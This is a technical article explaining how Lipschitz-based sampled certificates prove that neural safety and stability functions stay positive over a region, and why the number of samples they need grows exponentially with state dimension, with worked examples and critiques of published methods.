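# How many samples a Lipschitz safety certificate needs, and why the number grows exponentially with state dimension

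## What a sampled safety certificate proves

A Lipschitz safety certificate is a proof that a function of a system's state stays positive over a whole region, based on the function's values at finitely many states. Control engineers and machine-learning researchers use it when they can't settle the question by algebra, typically because the function is a neural network. The proof also needs a limit on how fast the function can change between states. The argument is only two lines long, but it is difficult to apply because the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system.

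### The state, the closed loop and the safety value

The state $x$ of a system is the list of numbers that fully describes it at one moment, and the length of that list is the state dimension $n$. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and angular velocity, so $n = 2$. The state of a pair of racing drones consists of three position coordinates and three velocity coordinates for each drone, so $n = 12$.

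Time advances in steps. At each step a controller, or policy, $\pi$ takes in the state and returns an input $\pi(x)$ (a torque, say), and the dynamics $f$ turn the state and the input into the next state. Once a designer has settled on a policy, the next state depends only on the present one:

$$x^+ = f(x, \pi(x)).$$

This combined map is the closed loop.

The safety value $V$ assigns a number to every state, and its designer intends positive numbers to mark safe states. The claimed safe set is the set of states where $V \ge 0$, and its boundary is the zero level set, where $V = 0$. $V$ can be a formula that someone wrote down, the solution of an optimal-control problem, or a neural network trained to approximate such a solution. People sample a network because they can't tell from its weights where it is positive.

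The remaining ingredient is the Lipschitz constant. $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of $V$ on a region if

$$|V(x) - V(y)| \le L\,\|x - y\|$$

for every two states $x$ and $y$ in it. Any larger number also qualifies, and gives a valid but weaker bound. The distance can be the ordinary Euclidean one, or the 1-norm (the sum of the coordinate differences), or another, but $L$ always belongs to a particular norm. The function $x_1 + x_2$, for example, has constant $\sqrt{2}$ in the Euclidean norm and 1 in the 1-norm.

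### The certificate inequality

Take a region and $N$ sampled states $x_1, \dots, x_N$. The covering radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance from any state in the region to its nearest sample. A finite set of samples that leaves no state farther away than $\varepsilon$ is a cover of the region, or $\varepsilon$-net. The certificate is then:

If $V(x_i) > L\varepsilon$ at every sample of an $\varepsilon$-net, then $V(x) > 0$ at every state of the region.

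For the proof, take any state $x$ in the region and a sample $x_i$ within $\varepsilon$ of it. Then

$$V(x) \;\ge\; V(x_i) - L\,\|x - x_i\| \;\ge\; V(x_i) - L\varepsilon \;>\; 0.$$

The condition is $m > L\varepsilon$, where the margin $m$ is the smallest sampled value. If a sampled value equals $L\varepsilon$, the same argument gives only $V \ge 0$ around that sample. The proof requires $L$ to be a true upper bound and the cover to have no gaps. It uses no probability or derivatives, and it assumes nothing about how $V$ was obtained.

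Suppose a network $V$ on the interval from 0 to 1 has Lipschitz constant $L = 2$ and is sampled at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Every point of the interval is within 0.1 of a sample, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ (half the spacing here, though not in higher dimensions), and $V$ must exceed $L\varepsilon = 0.2$ at each sample.

| Sample | $V$ at the sample | $V - L\varepsilon$ | Stretch around it | Outcome |
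| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 to 0.2 | positive throughout |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.2 to 0.4 | positive throughout |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.4 to 0.6 | positive throughout |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | −0.14 | 0.6 to 0.8 | undecided |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.8 to 1 | positive throughout |

The sample at 0.7 has the smallest value, $m = 0.06$, and fails the test, so the certificate for the whole interval fails too. This doesn't show that $V$ is negative anywhere. The function that joins the five values with straight lines never drops below 0.06 between them. But another function with the same five values and the same $L$ falls at slope 2 from the sample at 0.5, reaches −0.045 near $x = 0.65$, and climbs back to 0.06 at 0.7. The data fit both functions equally well, so determining whether $V$ goes negative between 0.6 and 0.8 requires more samples there or a smaller valid $L$.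 A negative sampled value, by contrast, would be a counterexample and would end the attempt at once.

The inequality also cannot certify that $V$ is positive all the way up to its zero level set, however fine the finite cover is. If $V$ is zero at some state, then $V$ is at most $L\varepsilon$ at every sample within $\varepsilon$ of that state, so those samples fail the inequality. A cover must have a sample within $\varepsilon$ of every state in its region, so the region has to end some distance before the zero level set.

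### Which function to sample

The proof uses a function's positive values at finitely many points to show that the function is positive on a whole region. Whether this implies anything about the system's safety depends on the function. Three functions are used in practice: the learned value, a residual that compares the value before and after one step, and a bound computed from a simulated trajectory.

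Sampling the learned value proves only that the network is positive on the region, not that trajectories starting there stay safe. For example, let the closed loop be $x^+ = 1.1x$, let the states beyond $x = 1$ be unsafe, and let $V(x) = 1 - x$, which is positive exactly at the states below 1 and has $L = 1$. Nine samples with covering radius 0.05 correctly certify that $V$ is positive on the interval from 0 to 0.9, because the smallest sampled value, 0.15, exceeds $L$ times the radius. Yet a system that starts at 0.5, inside that interval, enters the unsafe states on its eighth step.

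Training $V$ to approximate the true value function of a reachability problem does not reliably avoid this, even though the sign of the true function does indicate whether a state can be kept safe. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a function whose exact version is positive at precisely those states from which some policy can reach a target safely under the worst disturbance. Li, Lee and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning often settles on a suboptimal solution even when its training error is close to zero, and that the positive set of the network is then unreliable. In a drone-racing problem with 12 state variables, they drew starting states at random from the learned network's positive set and ran the learned policy under random disturbances. The policy succeeded from 88.9 percent of those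 states, and from 99.2 percent in a highway problem with 10 variables. Some of the failures may be due to the policy, since a better one might have succeeded from the same states. From the smaller sets that they certified by other means, the policy succeeded every time.

The invariance residual brings the dynamics in. It is the function

$$q(x) = V\big(f(x, \pi(x))\big) - (1 - \alpha)\,V(x), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

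If $q \ge 0$ at every state of the claimed safe set, then $V(x^+) \ge (1-\alpha)V(x) \ge 0$, so the next state is also in the set. The same holds at every later step, so the system never leaves the set. Such a set is called invariant. The number $\alpha$ limits how far $V$ can fall in one step. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a state with $V = 0.5$ must be followed by one with $V \ge 0.4$, while $\alpha = 1$ allows any next state in the set. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses the same inequality, with $\alpha > 0$, to define a discrete-time barrier function, the usual name for a $V$ that satisfies it.

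In the example above, the residual shows the problem for any $\alpha$. At $x = 1$, $V$ is zero, so $q = V(1.1) = -0.1$.

To certify $q$ one samples $q$ and uses the Lipschitz constant of $q$, which is larger than that of $V$ in most cases of interest. If the closed loop stretches distances by a factor of at most $L_f$, and $V$ has constant $L_V$, then the first term of $q$ has constant $L_V L_f$ and the second has $(1-\alpha)L_V$. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, prove the certificate in this form: if $q$ is at least $\delta$ at every sample, a covering radius of

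$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\delta}{L_V L_f + (1-\alpha)L_V}$$

is small enough to give $q \ge 0$ on the whole set. For a two-dimensional test system they estimated $L_V$ at 1.69 and $L_f$ at 1.43. With $\alpha = 0.2$ the constant of the residual comes to about 3.76, more than twice that of $V$, so at an equal margin the samples have to lie less than half as far apart.

However, sampling can still check the residual at the zero level set. There $q$ equals the value of $V$ at the next state, which is well above zero if the closed loop pushes the system inward. The cover can therefore extend over the whole claimed safe set, and it must, because trajectories could leave through any uncovered patch near the boundary.

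Invariance alone doesn't prove safety. A network that outputs 1 everywhere has $q = \alpha$ everywhere and passes for any positive $\alpha$, because a system can't leave a set that contains every state. Safety also requires $V$ to be negative at every unsafe state, which the same certificate can check when applied to $-V$ on the unsafe region. Mulagaleti and Del Prete leave this part to other tools, such as bound propagation, which passes whole boxes of inputs through a network's layers to bound the output. A safety proof can therefore use samples of the network's own value, but only alongside the check on the residual.

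The trajectory bound is computed by simulating the closed loop from a sampled state for a fixed number of steps. Each clearance along the trajectory is reduced by the most that starting elsewhere within $\varepsilon$ of the sample, or any permitted disturbance, could lower it. Li and colleagues show that the result is a lower bound on the true value function for every state in the ball around the sample. The calculation does not use the network's value, so if the bound is positive, every state in the ball reaches the target safely, however badly the network approximates the true value. Poor training can only make the bound negative more often. The guarantee lasts until the system reaches the target, whereas an invariance guarantee holds indefinitely. Both require either a correct model $f$ or a sound bound on its error.

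### From Lyapunov functions to barrier functions

The method was first used in machine learning to prove stability. A Lyapunov function $v$ is zero at a rest point, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step of the closed loop. The system therefore can't leave the set of states with $v \le c$, and it converges to the rest point from anywhere in that set. For $V = c - v$, the decrease condition is that the invariance residual with $\alpha = 0$ is strictly positive away from the rest point.

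*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) extended an earlier continuous-time method to discrete-time systems. It places a grid with covering radius $\varepsilon$ in the 1-norm over the state space and requires $v$ to fall by more than $L\varepsilon$ at each grid point in the set. Its $L$ is $L_v L_f(L_\pi + 1) + L_v$, where $L_\pi$ is the Lipschitz constant of the policy and $L_f$ here is that of the open-loop dynamics. This is Mulagaleti and Del Prete's constant at $\alpha = 0$, with the closed-loop Lipschitz constant written as $L_f(L_\pi + 1)$.

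Berkenkamp and colleagues learned part of the dynamics from noisy measurements, so they applied the check to an upper confidence bound on $v$ at the next state, and their theorem holds with a stated probability. The confidence band is the model's uncertainty at each state times a scaling factor. In the pendulum experiment, they replaced the conservative theoretical factor with a constant 2, which they say gives a high-probability guarantee for each state separately but not for all states jointly. They also wrote that checking a discretized domain "suffers from the curse of dimensionality" and suggested an adaptive grid for larger systems.

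A sampled check for stability always fails near the rest point. At the rest point $v$ doesn't change, so at any state within $\varepsilon$ of it $v$ can fall by at most $L\varepsilon$, and the check requires a larger fall. Every cover has a sample that close, so a finer grid doesn't help. Berkenkamp and colleagues handle this region by assuming from the outset a policy that stabilizes a small set around the rest point. Barrier functions don't need this assumption when $\alpha > 0$, because their residual at a rest point equals $\alpha V$, which is positive inside the safe set.

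In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) kept the check but defined $v$ as the squared length of a neural network's output. The network's layers map only zero to zero. This makes $v$ positive away from the rest point by construction, so samples are needed only to check that $v$ decreases.

*Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) applies the argument to barrier functions in continuous time, using $\varepsilon$-nets. It sets separate margins for three conditions: the function must be positive at samples well inside the safe region, be negative on a layer around the region, and satisfy the continuous-time counterpart of the residual condition at the demonstrated states. It exempts samples near the layer from the first condition so that the function has room to fall from its positive margin to its negative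 one without becoming too steep.

Their planar example had a covering radius of 0.0167 for the demonstrations and 0.0333 for the layer. The margins were 0.1 for the positive samples, 0.3 for the layer and 0.01 for the condition on the dynamics. Dividing each margin by the corresponding radius gives the steepest slope each check allows, which is about 6, 9 and 0.6 respectively. The group reports that all three checks held. But it took the Lipschitz constants from gradients at the samples, and a gradient at one point doesn't bound the slope over the ball around it, so the example is closer to strong numerical evidence than to a proof.

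Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, credit that work with the first such correctness conditions for learned barrier functions, and extend them to a controller that uses camera images instead of the state. *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (2020) covers systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps. Jena, Kalathil and Xie (2023), in *Meta-Learning-Based Adaptive Stability Certificates for Dynamical Systems*, use Lyapunov functions and check both positivity and decrease on a grid, treating the thresholds as tunable. Such a check is only a test, not a proof, wherever the threshold is below $L\varepsilon$. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses recorded single steps instead of a model of the dynamics, but it still assumes a known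 Lipschitz constant, in this case for the system itself.

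## Turning a safety margin into a number of samples

The certificate needs $m > L\varepsilon$, so the covering radius $\varepsilon$ must be less than $m/L$. Since $m$ is unknown before sampling, in practice one picks a target margin, sets $\varepsilon$ just under that target divided by $L$, and then checks that every sample reaches the target. Training can aim for the same margin. For example, Mulagaleti and Del Prete penalize their network wherever the invariance residual at a training sample falls short of a chosen margin, so that there is some margin left for the later check.

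Once $\varepsilon$ is fixed, the number of samples is a matter of geometry.

### From the radius to the spacing

The simplest cover is a cubic grid, which divides the region into cubes of side $s$ with one sample at the centre of each. The corners of a cube are the points farthest from its sample, and each corner is $s/2$ away along every axis. The total distance to a corner depends on whether it is measured in the Euclidean norm, the 1-norm or the maximum norm, which takes only the largest coordinate difference.

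| Norm | Covering radius $\varepsilon$ | Largest allowed spacing $s$ | "Value above $L$ times the spacing" is sound for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | $s/2$ | $2\varepsilon$ | every $n$ |
| Euclidean | $s\sqrt{n}/2$ | $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{n}$ | $n \le 4$ |
| 1-norm | $sn/2$ | $2\varepsilon/n$ | $n \le 2$ |

The last column concerns a common shortcut, which accepts a grid if every sampled value exceeds $L$ times the spacing $s$. In the Euclidean norm this works only when $\sqrt{n}/2 \le 1$, that is, when $n \le 4$. It fails, for example, when $n = 9$, $s = 0.1$, $L = 1$ and $V(x)$ is 0.12 minus the distance from $x$ to the nearest sample. Every sampled value is then 0.12, which exceeds $Ls = 0.1$, but the corners of the grid cells are 0.15 from the nearest sample, so $V$ is −0.03 there.

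The maximum norm looks like a free saving, since its radius doesn't grow with $n$. But $L$ changes with the norm too. For a differentiable $V$ on a box, with gradient $g$, the Lipschitz constant is the largest value of $\|g\|_1$ when the maximum norm measures distance, of $\|g\|_2$ when the Euclidean norm does, and of $\|g\|_\infty$ (the largest single partial derivative) when the 1-norm does. The value that a sample has to exceed is $L\varepsilon$ in each case, and

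$$\tfrac{s}{2}\,\|g\|_1 \;\le\; \tfrac{s}{2}\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2 \;\le\; \tfrac{s}{2}\,n\,\|g\|_\infty .$$

So on a cubic grid the maximum norm is never worse than the other two if all three constants are known exactly. How much it helps depends on $V$. If all the partial derivatives have the same size, the three thresholds are equal and there is no saving. If $V$ depends on only one coordinate, the constant is the same in every norm, and with $L = 1$ and $n = 12$ the thresholds are $0.5s$ for the maximum norm, $1.73s$ for the Euclidean norm and $6s$ for the 1-norm. If only a Euclidean constant $L$ is known, the constant for the maximum norm could be as large as $L\sqrt{n}$, and using that value gives the same spacing as the Euclidean norm.

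### Counting the grid

A cube of width $w$ needs $w/s$ cells along each axis, rounded up. With the Euclidean spacing this gives

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{w\sqrt{n}}{2\varepsilon} \right\rceil^{n}.$$

Mulagaleti and Del Prete give the same count for a box with unequal sides, rounding up separately for each axis and multiplying the results.

For a cube of width 2 with $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a margin just above 0.1, the number of samples per axis is $10\sqrt{n}$, rounded up. The last column assumes a billion evaluations a second.

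| $n$ | Samples per axis | $N$ | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 15 | 225 | under a microsecond |
| 4 | 20 | 160,000 | 0.16 milliseconds |
| 6 | 25 | $2.4 \times 10^{8}$ | 0.24 seconds |
| 8 | 29 | $5.0 \times 10^{11}$ | 8 minutes |
| 10 | 32 | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 13 days |
| 12 | 35 | $3.4 \times 10^{18}$ | 107 years |

Each new variable adds an axis, which multiplies the number of samples. It also lengthens the diagonal of a cell, so all the other axes need more samples too. The count therefore grows somewhat faster than exponentially. For each variable added, it is multiplied by about 27 when going from 2 to 4 variables and by about 55 when going from 10 to 12.

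Apart from rounding, halving the margin $m$ multiplies the number of samples $N$ by $2^n$, which is 4 for a pendulum ($n = 2$) and 4,096 for the pair of racing drones ($n = 12$). Doubling the Lipschitz constant $L$ has the same effect, so an overestimate of $L$ that hardly matters in two dimensions can make a run infeasible in twelve dimensions.

A margin of 0.1 is also generous compared with real examples. In their two-variable test, Mulagaleti and Del Prete required a residual margin of 0.01. They tested the samples with $\alpha = 0.2$ but needed the conclusion only for a larger $\alpha$, which loosens the requirement a little. For a final $\alpha$ of 0.4, their constants give a covering radius of about 0.0034, and they report 2.8 million samples when they use one radius for the whole set. A GPU can easily test that many, but at the same radius a cubic grid on a six-variable cube of width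 2 would need about $1.3 \times 10^{17}$ samples, which would take more than four years to test at a billion a second.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses a Lipschitz-based method as a baseline on a Lotka–Volterra population model with 2 to 100 variables. With two variables, the method finished in 86 seconds using a million samples. With 3, 5 and 10 variables, it had not converged after 12 hours, and with 50 it ran out of memory.

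The listed number of samples is 64 million at 3, 5 and 10 variables, which looks like it was fixed in advance, so these runs don't measure how fast the required number grows. On a cubic grid, 64 million samples would be 400 per axis with 3 variables and about 6 with 10. The baseline also has to find a certificate before it can check one, so sampling may not be the only reason it failed.

### How much a better layout could save

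A cubic grid is wasteful in the Euclidean norm because the balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around neighbouring samples overlap a lot. In the plane, shifting alternate rows so that the samples form equilateral triangles saves about 23 percent of the samples. The possible saving is larger in higher dimensions, and a volume argument bounds it.

If $N$ balls of radius $\varepsilon$ cover a region $K$, their volumes must add up to at least the volume of $K$. Hence

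$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{vol}(K)}{\mathrm{vol}(B_\varepsilon)}, \qquad \mathrm{vol}(B_\varepsilon) = \frac{\pi^{n/2}}{\Gamma(n/2+1)}\,\varepsilon^n ,$$

where $\Gamma(n/2+1)$ is the factorial of $n/2$ when $n$ is even. For the cube in the table at $n = 12$, the region has volume $2^{12} = 4096$ and a ball has volume $(\pi^6/720) \times 10^{-12}$, or about $1.34 \times 10^{-12}$. No cover can have fewer than about $3.1 \times 10^{15}$ samples.

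That is 1,100 times fewer than the cubic grid uses, and would shorten the run from 107 years to 36 days. No layout reaches this bound, because balls can't fill space without overlapping. By Stirling's approximation, the grid exceeds the bound by a factor of about $2.07^n/\sqrt{\pi n}$, so even a perfect layout could do little more than halve the number of samples per axis. At $n = 12$ the bound corresponds to 19.5 samples per axis instead of 35, and both numbers rise in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

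In the maximum norm, no layout improves on the cubic grid. The balls are cubes of side $2\varepsilon$, which fill space without gaps or overlap, so the grid meets the volume bound for this norm whenever $w$ is a multiple of $s$.

All this limits covers only. That every sampling method has to produce a cover is a separate claim, and it needs its own proof.

### Random samples

Random sampling avoids the layout problem, but the conclusion holds only with a stated confidence. Mulagaleti and Del Prete derive the number of samples needed. They work with the invariance residual, but the argument applies to any function with a known $L$, including $V$ itself.

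Draw $N$ states independently and uniformly from the region $K$, and suppose that $V \ge m$ at all of them. Call a state low if $V < m$ there. No low state turned up in $N$ draws, so low states probably occupy little of the region. A standard concentration inequality makes this precise: with confidence at least $1 - \theta$, the low states fill at most a fraction

$$\kappa = \frac{7\ln(2/\theta)}{3(N-1)}$$

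of the volume of $K$.

The next step turns this volume into a distance. A set with volume at most $\kappa\,\mathrm{vol}(K)$ can't contain a ball with radius larger than

$$r = \left(\frac{\kappa\,\mathrm{vol}(K)}{\mathrm{vol}(B_1)}\right)^{1/n}.$$

From every low state, then, a state that isn't low should be at most about $r$ away. The certificate inequality applies with $r$ as the covering radius, and holds if $r < m/L$. Setting $r = \varepsilon$ and solving for $N$ gives

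$$N \;\ge\; 1 + \tfrac{7}{3}\ln(2/\theta)\,\frac{\mathrm{vol}(K)}{\mathrm{vol}(B_\varepsilon)} .$$

The required number of samples is the volume bound multiplied by a constant, about 12.4 at 99 percent confidence. Mulagaleti and Del Prete point out that it still grows exponentially with the state dimension.

The step from volume to distance has a gap near the edge of $K$. It assumes that if a low state has no other kind of state within distance $r$, then the whole ball of radius $r$ around it is low. But that condition only guarantees that the part of the ball inside $K$ is low, and near the edge some of the ball lies outside $K$.

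The test can fail even in one dimension. Let $K$ be the interval from 0 to 1, let $L = 1$ and $m = 0.06$, and let $V(x) = \min(x - 0.04,\ 0.06)$. The low states fill the first tenth of the interval, so the largest ball that fits among them has radius 0.05. This is less than $m/L = 0.06$, so the test passes. But $V(0) = -0.04$, because the nearest state that isn't low is 0.1 away from 0, twice that radius.

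The gap widens quickly with dimension. Only $1/2^n$ of a small ball centered at a corner of an $n$-dimensional cube lies inside the cube. Mulagaleti and Del Prete also apply the step separately to layers between level sets of $V$, and in a thin layer nearly every state is close to the boundary.

They took the volume step from *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (Boffi, Tu and colleagues, 2020), whose theorem includes the missing condition. Boffi and colleagues sample whole trajectories instead of single states, and their theorem covers only trajectories whose starting state has its entire ball inside the sampled region. An invariance proof must also cover the states near the edge, so a better repair is to sample from a region that extends $\varepsilon$ beyond $K$ on every side. The function and its Lipschitz bound must be valid throughout that larger region, and the samples in the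 extra band must also reach the margin. Widening the cube from 2 to 2.2 multiplies its volume by only 3.1 at $n = 12$.

A shorter derivation handles the edge correctly and gives a better constant. Only the state $x^*$ where $V$ is smallest matters. If a single sample lands within $\varepsilon$ of $x^*$, then $V(x^*) \ge m - L\varepsilon > 0$, so $V$ is positive everywhere. Let $p$ be the fraction of the sampled region that lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x^*$. All $N$ samples miss this part with probability $(1-p)^N \le e^{-pN}$, which is at most $\theta$ once $N \ge \ln(1/\theta)/p$. If the sampled region contains the whole ball around $x^*$, this number of samples is the volume bound for that region multiplied by $\ln(1/\theta)$, which is 4.6 at 99 percent confidence. If the samples come from $K$ alone and $x^*$ is at a corner, $p$ is $2^n$ times smaller.

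For the same cube as before, at 99 percent confidence:

| $n$ | Cubic grid | Volume bound | Random, published formula | Random, widened cube, shorter derivation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 225 | 128 | 1,600 | 710 |
| 4 | $1.6 \times 10^{5}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{4}$ | $4.0 \times 10^{5}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{5}$ |
| 6 | $2.4 \times 10^{8}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{7}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{8}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{8}$ |
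| 8 | $5.0 \times 10^{11}$ | $6.3 \times 10^{9}$ | $7.8 \times 10^{10}$ | $6.2 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 10 | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | $4.0 \times 10^{12}$ | $5.0 \times 10^{13}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 12 | $3.4 \times 10^{18}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{15}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{16}$ | $4.4 \times 10^{16}$ |

Random sampling needs more samples than a cubic grid in low dimensions but fewer from about six variables on, because the ratio of the grid's sample count to the volume bound grows with dimension. At $n = 12$ it needs 76 times fewer samples than the grid, but drawing them would still take 17 months at a billion per second. Without the widened cube, a worst state at a corner would raise the number of random samples to about $5.8 \times 10^{19}$, which is more than the grid needs.

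However, the grid gives a stronger guarantee than the random samples. A grid is a cover, so it rules out negative values for every function with that $L$ and those sampled values. The random samples don't form a cover. They would probably have exposed this particular function if it were negative somewhere, but only if the function was fixed before anyone drew the samples. If a designer trains on the samples and then certifies with the same ones, or keeps retraining until a batch passes, the stated confidence is wrong.

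Boffi and colleagues analyse the case where the same data are used for both purposes, and their bound on the violating fraction grows with the number of parameters $k$ of the learned function. They combine this bound with the volume step for a Lyapunov function that decreases everywhere except in a ball of radius $\zeta$ around the rest point. The number of trajectories needed is then proportional to $k\,\zeta^{-2n}$, so halving the radius multiplies that number by $4^n$. They call such exponential dependence on dimension unavoidable without more structure.

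Splitting the region also lowers the confidence. The final confidence in Mulagaleti and Del Prete's theorem is $(1-\theta)^k$ for $k$ layers. One of their runs had 32 layers, and at 99 percent per layer that would leave only 72 percent overall. Dividing $\theta$ by 32 would restore the overall confidence to about 99 percent. Because $\theta$ appears only inside a logarithm, this raises the number of samples by only about two thirds.

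The volume step also shows why a low failure rate in testing is weak evidence about individual states. Boffi and colleagues trained a Lyapunov function on 50,000 simulated trajectories of a four-legged robot recovering from a push. From test trajectories, they obtained an upper bound of 1.11 percent (the median over 30 trials) on the share of trajectories that violate the decrease condition. In a 12-dimensional ball, violating states that fill 1.11 percent of the volume could form a smaller ball with more than two thirds of the radius.

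**A slower rate, with a flawed proof.** Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, train a Lyapunov function for robot arms and use it to correct torques that would break the decrease condition. They claim that the largest violation anywhere in the region is at most the average violation over $N$ random samples, plus a constant times

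$$\left(\frac{\ln(1/\theta)}{N}\right)^{1/(n+2)}.$$

The proof covers the region with small balls and applies Hoeffding's inequality at each centre. But Hoeffding's inequality bounds the distance between a sample average and the true average, not between a sample average and the value at a chosen point. For example, if the violation at $x$ is $x$ itself on the interval from 0 to 1, its maximum is 1 and its sample average tends to 1/2 as the number of samples grows, whereas the claimed bound implies that they converge.

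If no sample shows a violation, the average is zero and the claim is harmless, because the argument from the worst state then gives the faster rate $N^{-1/n}$. Another result by Cirrincione and Fagiolini, for a related condition, correctly uses the largest sampled value instead of the average, though its proof refers back to the same argument.

Even if the rate is correct, it guarantees little. For a two-joint arm, with a state of dimension $n = 10$, $N^{-1/(n+2)}$ is still 0.38 at $10^5$ samples, and it multiplies a constant that grows with the Lipschitz constant of the violation and the diameter of the region. They conservatively estimate the slope of the Lyapunov function alone at around 600, yet they write that batches of $10^4$ to $10^5$ samples give informative bounds for this arm. For their seven-joint arm, with 35 state dimensions, halving the error term would take $2^{37}$ (about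 140 billion) times as many samples.

### Disturbances add dimensions and controls don't

So far the only variables have been those of the state. Suppose that a disturbance $d$ with $p$ components also acts on the system at each step, such as wind on a drone. The invariance residual then depends on both, and the proof needs

$$q(x, d) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every state } x \text{ and every permitted disturbance } d.$$

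This statement covers a region with $n + p$ dimensions, so a sampled proof has to cover all of them. If each disturbance component has the same range and the same effect on $q$ as a state variable, the grid table gives the sample counts. Adding two disturbance components to a problem with four state variables increases the number of samples from 160,000 to $2.4 \times 10^8$.

A control input is different, because it only has to exist. For each state the proof needs one input $u$ that works, and it doesn't matter what the others would do. With a fixed policy this is automatic. Without one, a program can search for a suitable input $u_i$ at each sampled state $x_i$ and stop as soon as it finds one with $q(x_i, u_i) \ge m$. The same input then serves the whole cell around the sample:

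$$q(x, u_i) \;\ge\; q(x_i, u_i) - L\varepsilon \;>\; 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x_i .$$

Searching for an input at each sample multiplies the work per sample but adds no dimension to the grid. The resulting controller holds the input constant within each cell, so $L$ only has to bound how $q$ changes with the state and doesn't depend on a policy's Lipschitz constant. A failed search proves that no input works only if the search covered the inputs.

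Alavi and colleagues treat both control and disturbances. Their method is for systems that preserve an ordering of the states, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on that. For control, they check each cell of the state space with the one input that the controller returns. For disturbances, they check each cell against every combination of disturbance cells over all $k$ steps of the certificate's horizon. This can add $kp$ dimensions, where $p$ is the number of disturbance components. With two disturbance components and three steps, the four-variable problem becomes a ten-variable one.

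When a system has both a control input and a disturbance, the controller must usually choose its input without knowing the disturbance. The input chosen at a sampled state must then work for every disturbance, so the cover has $n + p$ dimensions and the control input still adds none.

A weak disturbance does not need to be sampled. If it can lower the residual by at most 0.05, one can set the disturbance to zero when sampling and subtract 0.05 from every value, much as Li and colleagues do in their trajectory bound. In the four-variable example, this leaves half of the 0.1 margin, so the spacing halves and the number of samples rises 16-fold, to 2.56 million. If the disturbance can use up the whole margin, one has to divide its range into pieces. When $q$ changes with $d$ at a bounded rate, cutting each component's range into $j$ equal parts divides the loss by $j$ and multiplies the number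 of samples by $j^p$.

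## Choosing the Lipschitz constant and widening the margin

The sample counts so far are for a fixed margin $m$ and Lipschitz constant $L$. Both depend on which function the designer certifies, how it is trained and how tightly its slope is bounded. Because $N$ grows as $(L/m)^n$, these choices can change it by many orders of magnitude.

### Only the ratio of margin to slope matters

The certificate needs a covering radius $\varepsilon$ below $m/L$. Multiplying $V$ by 10 multiplies both $m$ and $L$ by 10, so scaling up a network's output widens the margin without changing the required radius. A reported margin therefore means little without the corresponding $L$.

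The ratio $V(x_i)/L$ also can't exceed the distance from the sample $x_i$ to the zero level set of $V$, because $V$ can rise by at most $L$ per unit of distance from that set. If some sample lies 0.05 from the zero level set, the covering radius has to be below 0.05, however $V$ was trained. The signed distance to the boundary, positive inside the safe set and negative outside, reaches this limit everywhere, since its Lipschitz constant is 1 and its value is the distance itself.

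For a learned function, $V/L$ can be far below the ceiling. Suppose $V$ rises from −1 to 1 across a band 0.02 wide and is flat elsewhere, as a classifier of safe and failed states tends to be. Then $L = 100$, and $V/L$ is only 0.01 even at a state one unit from the boundary. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found this problem in classifiers of camera images and added a penalty on steep gradients to the training loss. In a simulated driving problem, the largest change in the classifier's output over one time step fell from 1.2 to 0.17 on average, with little effect on accuracy. But a stronger penalty generally shrank the outputs too, which offsets part of the gain in $m/L$. The penalty also applies only at training points, so it gives no upper bound on the slope.

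An $L$ that is $k$ times larger than necessary multiplies the count by $k^n$.

| Overestimate $k$ | $n = 2$ | $n = 6$ | $n = 12$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 11 | 130 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 100 | $10^6$ | $10^{12}$ |

With $k = 2$, the 12-variable grid that would take 107 years to evaluate would take about 440,000 years.

### The constant of the invariance residual

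The controller enters the residual's constant, $L_V L_f + (1-\alpha)L_V$, through the closed-loop constant $L_f$. If the open-loop dynamics have constant $L_x$ in the state and $L_u$ in the input, and the policy has constant $L_\pi$, then

$$\|f(x,\pi(x)) - f(y,\pi(y))\| \le (L_x + L_u L_\pi)\,\|x-y\| ,$$

so $L_f = L_x + L_u L_\pi$ is a valid choice. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a single constant for both arguments, in the 1-norm, and multiplied it by $L_\pi + 1$. That is simpler but never smaller.

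Both formulas can be very loose because they add effects that in reality cancel. For example, let the dynamics be $f(x,u) = x + 0.1u$ and the policy $\pi(x) = -5x$, so the closed loop halves the state at every step. With $V(x) = 1 - |x|$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the residual is $q(x) = 0.2 + 0.3|x|$.

| What is bounded | $L_f$ | Constant of $q$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamics with one constant for both arguments, then policy | 6 | 6.8 |
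| Dynamics with separate constants, then policy | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Closed loop as a whole | 0.5 | 1.3 |
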